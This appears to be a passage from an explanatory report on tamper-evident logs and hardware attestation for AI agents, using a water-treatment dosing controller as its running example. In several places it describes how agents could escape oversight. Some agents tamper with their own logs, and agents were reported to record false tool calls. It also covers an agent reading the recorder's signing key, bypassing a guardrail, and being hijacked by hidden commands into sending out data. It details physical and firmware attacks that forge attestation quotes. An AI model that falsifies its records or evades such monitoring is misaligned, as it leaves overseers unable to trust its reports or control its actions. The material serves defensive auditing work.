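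Checkpoints also reveal missing entries, because they include the number of entries in the log. If the regulator's 03:00 checkpoint records 180 entries and the operator later produces a log with 134, the regulator knows that 46 are missing. Entries written since the last checkpoint can still be lost unless a copy exists on another machine.

### When two readers see different logs

A dishonest operator might keep two logs that are identical up to 02:13. Entry 135 shows 4,800 grams an hour in the log the operator gives the pump's manufacturer to claim compensation, but 480 in the log it gives the regulator. Both logs have unbroken chains and valid signatures, so neither recipient can find anything wrong by checking only its own copy. Cryptographers call this equivocation, or a fork.

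The two readers will catch the operator as soon as they compare checkpoints. If two checkpoints have the same number of entries but different roots, and both carry the operator's signature, they prove misconduct that the operator can hardly deny. If the numbers of entries differ, the readers can demand a consistency proof, which the operator cannot produce across a fork. Crosby and Wallach therefore want either everyone who receives a checkpoint to pass it on to auditors at once, or the logger to publish its checkpoints where all readers see the same ones.

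The regulator and the manufacturer may never speak to each other, but they can rely on witnesses, independent parties who countersign a checkpoint only after verifying that it extends the last one they signed. If both readers require the same witness's signature, the operator needs that witness's help to maintain two versions of the log. Using several witnesses makes it harder to maintain two versions. If there are n witnesses and a checkpoint needs k of their signatures, any two valid checkpoints have at least 2k − n signers in common. With five witnesses, one corrupt witness can be enough to maintain two versions if a checkpoint needs three signatures, but at least three must be corrupt if it needs four.

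Machines can also exchange their latest log hashes and write the ones they receive into their own logs, as Schneier and Kelsey describe. Someone who alters past entries in one log must then alter its neighbours' logs too to hide the change. This is useful against an intruder who controls one machine, but much less so against an operator who owns all of them.

A timestamping authority does not solve the problem alone, since it will stamp any hash it receives, including one from each version. Each stamp shows only that a version existed by a certain time. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a blockchain, treating the earliest hash for a given recorder and batch as the true one and a later conflicting hash as evidence of cheating. Readers need to know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, because otherwise the operator could use a separate account for each version.

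### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues built these layers into a prototype for AI agents and measured what each one adds. For every action, the prototype records what the model proposed, which policy checks ran, whether a person approved, what command ran and what changed as a result. It also records the sources the model drew on, the software versions and who delegated the task. It omits the model's reasoning, partly because reasoning varies between models and partly because providers may prohibit logging it.

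The recorder first converts each event into a fixed format. A hash depends on the exact bytes, and common formats such as JSON let two programs write the same number or the same set of fields differently, so an honest log could fail verification. It then adds the event to a hash chain. After every 100 events, it builds a Merkle tree with root Mₜ and links it to the previous batch:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

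The system publishes only Rₜ on the blockchain. It can encrypt each event under its own key and store the events elsewhere, so an operator can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest.

For the main test, the team tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at its end, and counted how often the verifier detected the tampering.

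| Tampering | Plain JSON log | Hash chain | Merkle batches added | Anchoring added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The detection rate was 90% because the chain exposed edits at nine of the ten positions and missed the edit to the last event, which has no later event to check it against. Random edits to a log of 10,000 events would be missed far less often, since only one in 10,000 would hit the last event. But an intruder who wants to hide what he has just done will target that event.

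The plain-chain and Merkle figures also need care, because both describe an attacker who can change events but not the stored hashes. An attacker who recomputed the later hashes after each edit would have defeated the plain chain every time, so the tests evidently left those hashes in place. The Merkle result depends on the hashes that the recorder stored when it sealed the batch. Against an operator who controls the whole machine, only the anchored version offers much protection, and even there the team says that detecting missing entries at the end of the log after a break-in requires copies on another machine.

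The overhead is small. Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds with every layer switched on, compared with 20.3 for a plain JSON log, and storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because it closed a batch, which requires signing a blockchain transaction. The prototype signs while the agent waits, but a finished product could sign in the background. The team replayed only 38 events from real agents, and all the timings come from a single computer.

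At the prices the team assumed, anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a low-fee network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The waterworks produces one entry a minute, or about 526,000 a year, so it would pay around $12 a year on the low-fee network, but each batch would stay open for 100 minutes. Batches of ten would cut this to ten minutes and cost about $120 a year.

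Hashing cannot remove some weaknesses. An operator can delay anchoring while it decides what to put in the log, so someone has to watch for late batches. If the stored events are lost, the hash on the blockchain proves that a log existed but not what it contained. The team also excludes completeness from its goals, so an auditor needs another way to find out about events that never reached the recorder.

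### Who holds the signing key

All of these methods assume that the AI system cannot freely use the recorder's key. If the system can read the key, it can falsify every entry made since the last outside checkpoint. Hiding the key in a file on the same machine is weak protection, because a program with administrator rights can search the recorder's memory for it. The recorder should run on a separate machine, or at least under an account whose rights the AI system cannot obtain. Special hardware can hold the key even more securely.

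If the recorder signs any text the agent sends, the agent can get false entries signed without having the key. In the Hugging Face incident, such a recorder would have validly signed the agents' false tool calls. At the waterworks, the recorder should read the pump command from the line to the pump and the chlorine level from the sensor, and label the model's stated reason as the model's own words.

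Human approvals need separate keys too. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, covers agents that have halted and need a person's permission to resume. The system assembles the evidence, and a named person adds a decision and signs both together with a private key that the system doesn't have. This prevents the agent from approving its own restart and the person from later denying the approval. In Fernandez's tests, the verifier rejected all 1,800 altered, forged or replayed approvals, which mostly confirms that standard signatures work as intended. The design doesn't protect against a stolen key or an engineer who signs without reading. Fernandez suggests requiring signatures from several people for more serious decisions.

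None of these precautions stops the operator from altering the log, so the regulator still needs its own checkpoints.

### The logs that agents keep today

Most AI agents have nothing close to these protections. Pirch and colleagues managed to tamper with the logs of three open-source agents, OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw. Security is IronClaw's main selling point, and NemoClaw runs OpenClaw in a restricted environment with some log protection, but neither stopped the attack. The fourth agent, Nanobot, resisted it, possibly because of its limits on file access, though the researchers found no dedicated log protection in it. The researchers recommend that only the runtime, the trusted part of the harness, should be able to write to the log, and that the storage should be append-only or tamper-evident.

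Linux has offered a basic form of this for years. An administrator can mark a file as append-only, so that ordinary programs can add lines but cannot change old ones. But an agent with administrator rights can remove the mark.

Commercial monitoring tools for agents keep richer records, but Bindschaedler and colleagues observe that these tools are designed for debugging and assume a cooperative operator. Amazon's CloudTrail, which logs activity in Amazon's cloud, chains signed digests of its log files. Customers can use the digests to check whether the files were later changed, but they have to trust Amazon. A draft internet standard for agent logs includes a hash chain and makes signatures optional. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) found in *AI Identity*, a survey of standards for AI agents, that no format for audit records across organisations had yet been widely adopted.

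The full set of protections in the prototype added less than 30 microseconds to a typical event, so processing time does not explain the gap. For most agents, the best first step would be to move the log somewhere the agent cannot write, because a hash chain adds little protection until that is done.

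## How can hardware show which software and model are running?

A log can have an unbroken hash chain and a checkpoint in the regulator's files even if it came from a machine running the wrong model. Suppose the waterworks told its regulator that an audited model sets the chlorine dose, then replaced that model with a cheaper one. The harness would keep signing entries with the same key. Sokolov points out in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) that a signature shows that the runtime held the key but does not identify the runtime.

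In remote attestation, hardware in the machine signs a statement about the software loaded there, and a distant party compares the statement with what it expects. In this field, a "measurement" is the hash of a program, configuration or model file, not a sensor reading.

### One attestation, step by step

Suppose the AI controller runs on a server with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds keys and a small set of registers. No program can write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only extend them. As Ferro, Ciravegna and colleagues explain in *Metrics Gathering for AI-based Trust Assessment* (2025), the chip joins the new measurement to the register's old value, hashes the two together and stores the result:

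new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

This is the same construction as a hash chain, but the latest hash sits inside a chip.

Measured boot fills the registers. When the server starts, code in read-only memory runs first. It hashes the bootloader, extends a register with that hash, and only then starts the bootloader. The bootloader does the same for the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can do it for the harness and the model file. If P₀ is the starting value and m₁ to m₄ are the measurements of the bootloader, kernel, harness and model, the register goes through these values:

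P₁ = H(P₀ ‖ m₁), P₂ = H(P₁ ‖ m₂), P₃ = H(P₂ ‖ m₃), P₄ = H(P₃ ‖ m₄)

A different model file gives a different m₄ and therefore a different P₄. A hostile program can't hide its own measurement, because the layer below recorded it before the program started. The program can extend the register again, but it can't practically find an input that returns the register to the approved value. Restarting the server resets the register, but measurement then starts again from the read-only code.

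To check the server, the regulator sends a nonce. The TPM returns a quote, which is a signature over the register values and the nonce, made with a key that stays in the chip. The regulator checks that the signing key traces back to the chip's maker, that the nonce is the one just sent, and that the register values match reference values computed in advance from the approved software. If all three checks pass, the regulator has good evidence that the server loaded the approved files.

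The TPM stores whatever measurements other components send it and does not inspect the software itself. The root of trust therefore includes the first piece of measuring code as well as the TPM.

### Who checks the evidence

The usual vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, published in 2023 as RFC 9334 of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. The document defines three main roles. The attester, such as the waterworks' server, produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises that evidence, and the relying party uses the verifier's result to decide what to do. Two other roles supply what the verifier needs. An endorser, usually the chip maker, vouches for the hardware, and a reference value provider supplies the expected hashes.

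In one of the document's examples, which is similar to the waterworks, a device attached to dangerous equipment, such as a chemical process, accepts commands only from a machine that has passed attestation. At the waterworks, the relying party would be the local controller that drives the pumps, so a failed check would have an immediate physical effect even if nobody was reading the log.

The architecture lets one organisation take several roles. If the waterworks company both runs the verifier and supplies the reference values, the regulator learns only that the company approves of its own software. The regulator needs a verifier that the company does not control and reference values from the software version that an auditor examined. Trusted Computing Group similarly says that a software hash becomes meaningful only once it is tied to something like an audit. It suggests that vendors either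 pay for one vetted audit that all their customers can use or publish their programs for anyone to inspect.

### The four result tiers

A relying party can't be expected to interpret raw register values from every make of chip. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (AR4SI), a draft IETF standard by Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), defines a common format in which a verifier can report up to eight claims about a machine. These cover its hardware, its individual identity, its configuration, its executables, its file system, the secrecy of its memory, the secrecy of its storage, and the data it takes from elsewhere. Each claim is an integer from −128 to 127 and falls into one of four tiers.

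| Tier | Meaning | Example at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| None | The verifier makes no assertion | The verifier does not recognise the GPU's evidence |
| Affirming | The evidence supports the claim | The server loaded only approved programs |
| Warning | The verifier has found a reason for caution | The approved firmware has a known vulnerability |
| Contraindicated | The verifier considers the machine untrustworthy in this respect | The server loaded a program on the verifier's list of forbidden software |

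If several tiers apply to one claim, the verifier has to report the worst.

For executables, a value of 2 means that only approved programs loaded during and after the boot process, while a value of 3 covers the boot process alone. Both values are in the affirming tier, so a relying party that looks only at the tier can't tell whether the result covers programs loaded after boot. The working group has discussed this, and the IETF's *AR4SI and EAR*, slides from a meeting in Bangkok, lists splitting the claim into boot time and run time among its "hot topics". The 2026 draft still has a single claim.

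The data claim is useful for a plant because it carries a warning when a machine takes data from sources that do not attest themselves. The waterworks' server would get this warning for as long as it relies on an ordinary chlorine sensor, so the regulator could see from the result that the evidence covers the server but not the sensor.

AR4SI is not yet a stable basis for a contract. Its current version, the tenth, expires on 19 November 2026 unless the working group renews it. Voit and colleagues' 2025 version lapsed in February 2026, before the tenth appeared.

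### Protected memory on processors and GPUs

A TPM records what a machine loaded, but does not stop an administrator from reading or changing the memory afterwards. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor encrypts a region of memory so that the operating system and other software on the host cannot read it. The processor also signs a report that includes a measurement of what the region contained at the start. Intel's SGX protects a single process in this way. Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA protect a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential virtual machine. Most of these protections target hostile software, and an attacker with physical access is harder to defend against.

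Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs) or other accelerators, so the protected region has to extend beyond the main processor. According to the Trusted Computing Group, newer accelerators support SPDM, a protocol for authenticating hardware components and setting up encrypted links between them. The encrypted link ends inside the confidential virtual machine, so the host's operating system handles only ciphertext. The GPU also produces its own signed evidence. This makes the server a composite device under RFC 9334, in which each part attests itself and a lead attester collects the evidence and passes it to the verifier.

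The verifier has to check every part, because a genuine processor connected to an unverified GPU is little evidence of where the model ran. Larger machines will probably make this harder. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that on NVIDIA's B300 systems, a customer's protected area is a partition of the network that joins the GPUs, rather than a single whole device.

### What the protection costs

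Calculations run at almost full speed. *The Serialized Bridge* measured matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, at 0.998 times normal speed on a protected B300. The slowdown comes from the link between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU, where transfers must happen one at a time, whereas ordinary inference software overlaps them to save time.

How much confidential computing slows a system depends on the software's settings. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads with and without protection on one machine with B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. A well-configured system lost about 1–3% of its throughput, while standard inference software lost 30–40%, a drop they attribute to avoidable settings. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in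 a low figure, so a buyer should test its own workload before relying on the 1–3%.

They attribute the performance loss partly to encrypted traffic between GPUs and partly to a fixed overhead for each operation the host sends to the GPU. Larger batches spread the fixed overhead over more requests. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the older H200, where the loss shrank as batches and inputs grew.

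The waterworks is at the unfavourable end of this range because it sends one small request a minute, but it can wait up to a minute for each reply. Even if a 40% loss of throughput slowed replies in proportion, a five-second reply would take a little over eight seconds.

### Binding a log entry to an attestation

Unless something connects a machine's quote to the log of its actions, an operator could attest a server running the approved model and take the log from another server. Sokolov's experiment connects them through a field in the quote that the requester can fill. He hashed the recorded outcome of an action, combined the hash with the verifier's fresh nonce, and had the TPM sign the result together with its registers, one of which held a measurement standing for the model. He then tested four cases.

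| Case | What the verifier received | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good state | A fresh quote from the approved configuration | Attested | All checks passed |
| Swapped model | A fresh quote with a different model measurement | Contested | A register did not match its reference value |
| Replayed quote | The first quote again, in reply to a new nonce | Expired | The nonce was old |
| Forged outcome | A different outcome presented with the first quote | Rejected | The outcome did not match the signed hash |

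Sokolov combines the platform verdict with a separate verdict on whether the action was authorised. He is most interested in cases where the log shows an authorised action but the platform verdict is "Contested". At the waterworks, that would be a properly approved pump command from a server running the wrong model, a problem that a reviewer could not detect from the log alone.

The experiment ran on swtpm, a program that emulates a TPM, on one workstation. The action record was synthetic, the "model" was a short stand-in value, and the verifier was a minimal substitute that did not check a chip maker's certificates. Sokolov therefore says the result demonstrates that the protocol works, and he claims no hardware guarantee. He says the binding technique is standard and his contribution is to apply it to records of an agent's actions.

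The forged-outcome test covers changes made to the outcome after the TPM has signed it, but not a false outcome that a hostile program submits for signing. The verifier therefore also has to know that the measured software lets only the recorder request quotes.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a similar binding on a real cloud service. A guardrail is software that checks an agent's inputs, tool calls or answers and blocks those that break a rule. The developer of an online agent can claim to use a guardrail without running it, and users cannot tell.

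In one system, an open-source program containing the guardrail starts inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which measures the program. The developer's private agent loads afterwards, and all its traffic passes through the guardrail. For each answer r to an input x, the TEE signs a document containing the program's measurement and Hash(x, r). The user computes the expected measurement from the public source code and compares it with the signed measurement. The agent's prompts and design stay secret.

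The team tested the system with OpenClaw agents on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The check caught an altered line of guardrail code in all 10 trials, an altered byte in the signed document in all 100, and an altered answer in all 100. Hashes and signatures should catch such changes every time, so these results confirm that the implementation is correct. Running inside the TEE made the guardrail and the agent 25–38% slower, and each signed document took another tenth of a second. The server cost about 18 times as much per hour as a minimal unprotected one, mainly because the enclave needs far more memory.

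Jin and colleagues stress that the result does not prove safety. In their tests, a guardrail based on the model Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, and the attestation would still have been valid each time it missed some. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can practise against it until harmful answers get through. The agent itself is also unmeasured. If it can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues therefore suggest letting developers add only prompts, not executable code.

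The set-up also could not verify which models were running. The agent's model (GPT-5.1) and Llama Guard both ran on outside services that the enclave contacted over the internet. The attestation covered only the code that called those services, so anyone relying on it had to trust that the services ran the models they advertised.

### Changes after loading

A measurement describes a file only as it was when it was hashed. If an intruder later exploits a bug in the harness and changes its code in memory, the registers keep their approved values and a fresh quote still passes. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can narrow this gap by continuing to hash files as programs open them, but it does not measure code injected directly into memory, because that code is never opened as a file.

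*Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) notes that attestation certifies what software is installed but does not guarantee what the device then computes. It uses a stronger method for small devices, called proof of execution. The verifier sends a challenge, and the device's root of trust supervises one run of a particular function. The root of trust aborts the run if anything interferes, and issues signed evidence only if the run finishes. The function can include the code that reads a sensor, so a chlorine sensor with this feature could show that approved code had produced its reading, but not that the reading was correct.

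### Weights, prompts and the log collector

Attestation can cover the operating system and harness but leave out the model. A TEE's initial measurement covers the code and configuration present at launch, but the program may load the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) later as ordinary data. To cover the model too, the measured program has to hash the weights file and either report the hash or refuse to load an unapproved file. Sokolov notes that not all deployments do this.

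The same goes for the prompt, since a changed sentence in the waterworks' instructions could alter the dose as much as a different model would. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) proposes a signed record for AI systems that help score grant applications. The record links hashes of the original application and its cleaned-up text to the time, the result, and measurements of the model and scoring rules. An applicant's auditor could use it to check that the declared system processed the declared document, but Bicakci says this does not show that the score was right.

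A verifier also needs to know what collects the log. Ferro and colleagues compared two ways to record events on Linux. In one, a modified kernel extends a TPM register with a hash of each event. The other uses eBPF, a facility for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel, and passes the events to an ordinary program, which signs them without strong hardware backing. An intruder could substitute false events during that transfer, and a TPM that received them would attest them like any others. Each method added about 4% to the time Linux took to start a program, so speed doesn't favor the eBPF method. The modified kernel is more secure, but somebody has to maintain it.

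### Updates and reference values

A security patch changes a program's hash, so the waterworks' server fails attestation after an update unless the verifier already has the new reference value. Ferro and colleagues warn that the number of valid states grows exponentially in complex systems. Ten components with three acceptable versions each can be combined in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways, each with its own final register value. A verifier can avoid listing them all by requesting the individual measurements, checking each against 30 approved hashes, and recomputing the register value to confirm that the list of measurements is accurate. Someone must still supply those 30 hashes and withdraw the ones for versions with known flaws.

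The Trusted Computing Group worries that one false failure could lead to AI hardware worth millions being condemned. At the waterworks, the more likely harm is that staff see a failure after every patch and learn to override it. The company and the regulator can prevent most of this by agreeing on the new hash before the patch goes in, with a faster process for emergency fixes.

### Outputs that nobody can reproduce

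An auditor may not be able to confirm an attested entry by running the same model on the same input, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Sokolov explains that a reproducible record would need to include the settings for choosing words and the exact state of the random number generator. Even these may not be enough, because a GPU adds numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary, and rounding then gives slightly different totals. The auditor would need to keep the whole numerical process the same.

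The binding still holds when the output is random. It shows that a particular output was tied to a particular machine state at about that time, but it can't show that the model would give the same output again or that no other program wrote it.

### Attesting what an agent does

An approved model on approved hardware can still follow an attacker's instructions. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem on supercomputers, where an agent with a legitimate user's permissions may read a data file that contains hidden commands. Every software hash stays correct in such an attack, so the paper's system, AEGIS, checks the agent's actions against a list of the files its task allows it to read, the network addresses and tools it may use, and the amount of data it may send.

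An eBPF program on each machine monitors the agent's requests to the operating system. Once a second, a collector signs a summary and sends it to a central verifier, which can slow the agent down, block its access to files, suspend its job, or end it. The verifier also compares agents with one another, because one hijacked agent can leave data in a shared folder for another to send out.

The team staged four kinds of attack, three times each, and AEGIS detected all of them after a median of about half a second. By then the agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes. The delay depends on the reporting interval, and was five seconds when reports came every ten seconds. AEGIS raised no false alarms during six harmless workflows with 42 actions in total. The tests were small, and the system's own designers wrote them. In one controlled comparison, AEGIS caught the fourth attack only with an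 optional list of known attack patterns, which an attacker could try to avoid.

AEGIS also assumes that the kernel and collector have not been compromised. Measured boot could support this assumption by showing that the machine loaded the approved versions of both. AEGIS counts an action as a violation only if the list forbids it, so what it catches depends on whoever writes the list. For the waterworks, the list would have to include a maximum pump rate, and the check would have to be on the line to the pumps, because the operating system may not be able to tell a command for 4,800 grams an hour from one for 480.

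### Attestation at the waterworks

For the waterworks' controller, the measurements should cover the kernel, harness, recorder, weights, prompt and dosing limits. The regulator's verifier holds the reference values from the last audit. Each hour it sends a nonce, and the TPM signs a quote that includes a hash of the log's latest checkpoint, so one quote covers 60 entries. The quote also includes a restart count, so the operator cannot boot a different system at 02:05 and restore the approved one by 03:00 without changing the count.

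After a failed result, the local controller should ignore the AI controller and dose by a fixed rule, such as 1.2 grams of chlorine per cubic metre of flow, which gives the usual 480 grams an hour. Switching off the pumps instead would leave the water untreated.

Suppose the log shows the command for 4,800 grams at 02:14. If the 03:00 quote has the wrong model measurement, investigators should ask who replaced the file. If everything matches and the server has not restarted, the approved model probably issued the command. However, an intruder could have changed the harness in memory, and a second, unreported machine connected to the pumps would not appear in the quote. The investigators would then examine the model's inputs from that night, starting with the chlorine reading. They can run the approved model on the recorded inputs a few hundred times and count how often it issues the 4,800-gram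 command.

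## What can defeat hardware attestation?

A signed quote from the waterworks' server is good evidence only if the signing key is still secret, the chip's firmware works correctly, nobody hostile has had physical control of the machine, and the chip maker is honest. In 2025 and 2026, researchers stole keys, found exploitable flaws and tampered with memory on current server processors, but the maker's honesty is harder for outsiders to test.

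Most of this research concerns trusted execution environments (TEEs). Suppose the waterworks moves its AI controller into a confidential virtual machine, so that an intruder on the host cannot change the harness in memory. The virtual machine can run on a server in the waterworks' own pump house or on one rented in a cloud provider's data centre. The regulator receives the same kind of quote either way, but should trust the one from the pump house much less. Going back to the TPM would not prevent physical tampering, because someone who can open the server can interfere with the components that send the TPM its measurements.

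### Flaws in firmware and processors

A confidential virtual machine depends on the processor's firmware to set up its protection. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), at ETH Zurich, found a way to mislead the security processor in AMD's server chips during this setup. Their attack, Fabricked, lets whoever controls the host's software read and change the protected memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports a success rate of 100%. CISPA, a German information security research centre, describes another flaw, StackWarp, which affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 and also gets around the protection of confidential virtual machines.

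Chip makers can repair many such flaws with updates, but the updates take time to reach customers. The Hacker News (2026) reports two further attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP, Mior and Skyfall. AMD's first fixes are dated 12 August 2026, but it planned to give server makers the platform firmware only in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. Customers then have to get the update from their server maker. In the meantime, a verifier can mark the machine with a warning, and the waterworks and its regulator have to decide whether to keep relying on it for dosing.

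An update also comes too late if an attacker has already used the flaw to steal a key. The stolen key still produces valid signatures until somebody revokes it, and its holder may be able to claim that the machine runs the repaired firmware.

### Attacks on server memory

In September and October 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks that use a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. All three exploit deterministic memory encryption. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that this type of encryption always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address.

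The WireTap attack, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, worked against Intel's SGX on servers with older DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek reports that the team extracted an attestation key from a machine with fully trusted status. The equipment cost under $1,000 and the attack took under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs. The forged quotes passed Intel's verification software. One blockchain's test network accepted a forged attestation and released a secret meant for protected machines.

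Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack. KU Leuven says the attack device cost less than 50 euros and worked on both Intel and AMD servers. Intel acknowledges that the attack gives read and write access to SGX-protected memory, and that an attacker can then target attestation keys.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. They built their equipment for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. They extracted a key from an Intel machine with "UpToDate" status, the highest level of trust, and could then sign any SGX or TDX report they liked. They also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server chips.

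A forged quote of this kind would pass every check the regulator makes. Intel issued its certificate, and its measurements match the reference values because the forger copied them in. The nonce doesn't prevent this, since whoever holds the key can sign a fresh one. The waterworks could run a cheap model in the pump house and send the regulator forged quotes every hour showing that it was running the audited one.

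The GPU's attestation fails too, because NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation while running workloads without TEE protection. They could also present the attestation of a GPU in a different computer as their own. They defeated applications including a front end for a language model, so users of such a service could receive valid attestation even though the service was unprotected.

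A fourth attack followed in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) made some of the processor's writes to memory disappear. Because the memory lacks freshness protection, the processor then read old data as if they were current. On Intel's TDX, the team could forge attestation reports. Earlier DDR5 devices had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice, but the DDRop device runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* puts its cost at under $200 and describes the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP as more limited. Encryption that never repeated a ciphertext would remove the weakness behind the 2025 attacks, but it would stop DDRop only if the processor could also tell old data from new.

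### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

Some attacks redirect a connection after the client has checked genuine evidence. Attested TLS combines attestation with the protocol that encrypts most internet connections, so that a client can check what software is running at the other end. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection. None prevented an attack in which the client verifies a legitimate server but sends its encrypted data to a malicious one. The weakness affected products including the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

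At the waterworks, the local pump controller could check the audited server and then take its commands from a different one, so engineers need to test the whole connection as well as the attestation quote.

### The chip makers' reply

Intel and AMD say that physical attacks are outside these products' threat model, the set of attacks they are designed to resist. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company therefore plans no mitigations. Intel declined to issue a CVE (the standard public identifier for a vulnerability) for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintained the same position for DDR5 servers, and both companies repeated it after DDRop.

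Intel points to a 2021 publication in which it had already set this limit, and says that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against someone with physical access. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) objects that physical access is exactly the threat that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against. Chuang and colleagues trace the disagreement to the operator's role. Chip makers designed server TEEs for data centres and rely on the operator for physical security, but many customers use TEEs so that they don't have to trust the operator.

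Whether the reply is adequate therefore depends on who has the machine. If the waterworks rents a server from a large cloud company, its staff can't get into the data centre, and the cloud company has little reason to falsify chlorine records. The chip makers' assumption holds, and the regulator can give the quote considerable weight. If the server is in the pump house, the waterworks has the key to the room. The threat model then leaves out the adversary the regulator worries about most, and $1,000 of equipment is cheap compared with the likely cost of a poisoning case.

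Intel advises relying parties to understand how well the platforms they trust are physically protected, but an ordinary attestation quote doesn't contain this information. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines but doesn't add its own signature to their TDX quotes. Someone could run the same firmware at home and produce a quote that looks the same.

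Even a guarded data centre has maintenance staff, who KU Leuven warns could carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace. The Ritual employee's essay argues that such an attack on a large cloud company would involve enough people that somebody would probably notice or talk. Both can be right, since an attack that leaves no trace in the machine may still have human witnesses. But the essay's argument rests on a judgement about organisations, which a verifier cannot check.

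### The vendor and the state

The chip maker certifies the keys and writes the firmware, so a dishonest maker could approve a false attestation without attacking anything. A state might also compel an honest maker to do so. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly retain the root keys of the processors they ship, and that the US government could force them to disclose keys with a national security letter, a demand for records that comes with a gag order. The government issued over 11,000 such letters in 2023. The essay calls its argument about chip makers speculative, and it is unclear whether a power to demand records extends to signing keys. If it did, the key alone would be enough to forge a quote, but reading a customer's protected data would also require access through the cloud company.

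*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) considers a compromised supply chain a more serious threat from states than physical attacks on chips. Taking apart thousands of chips is impractical even for a government, but a backdoor added during design, manufacture or packaging affects every chip in a production run.

Using chips from several vendors can reduce this risk to log integrity. If two recorders with chips from different makers log the same pump commands, a false entry in one will disagree with the other. But this increases the risk to secrecy, because each extra machine that holds a secret is another place to steal it from.

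### Defences and how ready they are

Guarded premises are the most mature defence. Large cloud companies already have guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, although it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous. For the pump house, the regulator could put a numbered seal on the server's case and send an inspector to check it. Ansari argues that such tamper evidence is the right standard for governance hardware in general, following the model of nuclear inspections.

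Sealing one server is not enough if the verifier accepts a quote from any genuine Intel chip, because the company could extract a key from a second machine. The verifier should accept quotes only from the processor inside the sealed case. Chuang and colleagues call this kind of list of approved processors a more restrictive alternative to checking that a machine is in a secure cloud, and say that several blockchain projects are adopting both.

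Revoking a stolen key is routine once someone knows about the theft. But WireTap and TEE.fail extracted keys from machines that still had fully trusted status, so a verifier would have had no reason to revoke the keys. The owner of a vulnerable machine can also repeat the attack on the replacement key.

Newer schemes are meant to show who controls a machine. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement lets an operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. The Ritual employee's essay called this the most important near-term development, but said Intel had not released the tools and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD's SEV-SNP. Proof of Cloud, a joint project of several blockchain companies, sends human witnesses to confirm where specific hardware is. Its planned cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring are not yet running.

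A chip can also help to prove its location by answering a challenge quickly. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within time t puts the chip at a distance of at most

d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light. A reply within one millisecond means that the chip is no more than about 150 kilometres away. Ansari rates software versions of this method as near-term and cites an estimate of under $1 million for setting up and running a network of several dozen landmark servers. This precision may be enough for export controls, but it can't distinguish a guarded data centre from a garage in the same city. A stolen key could also answer from any machine near the landmark.

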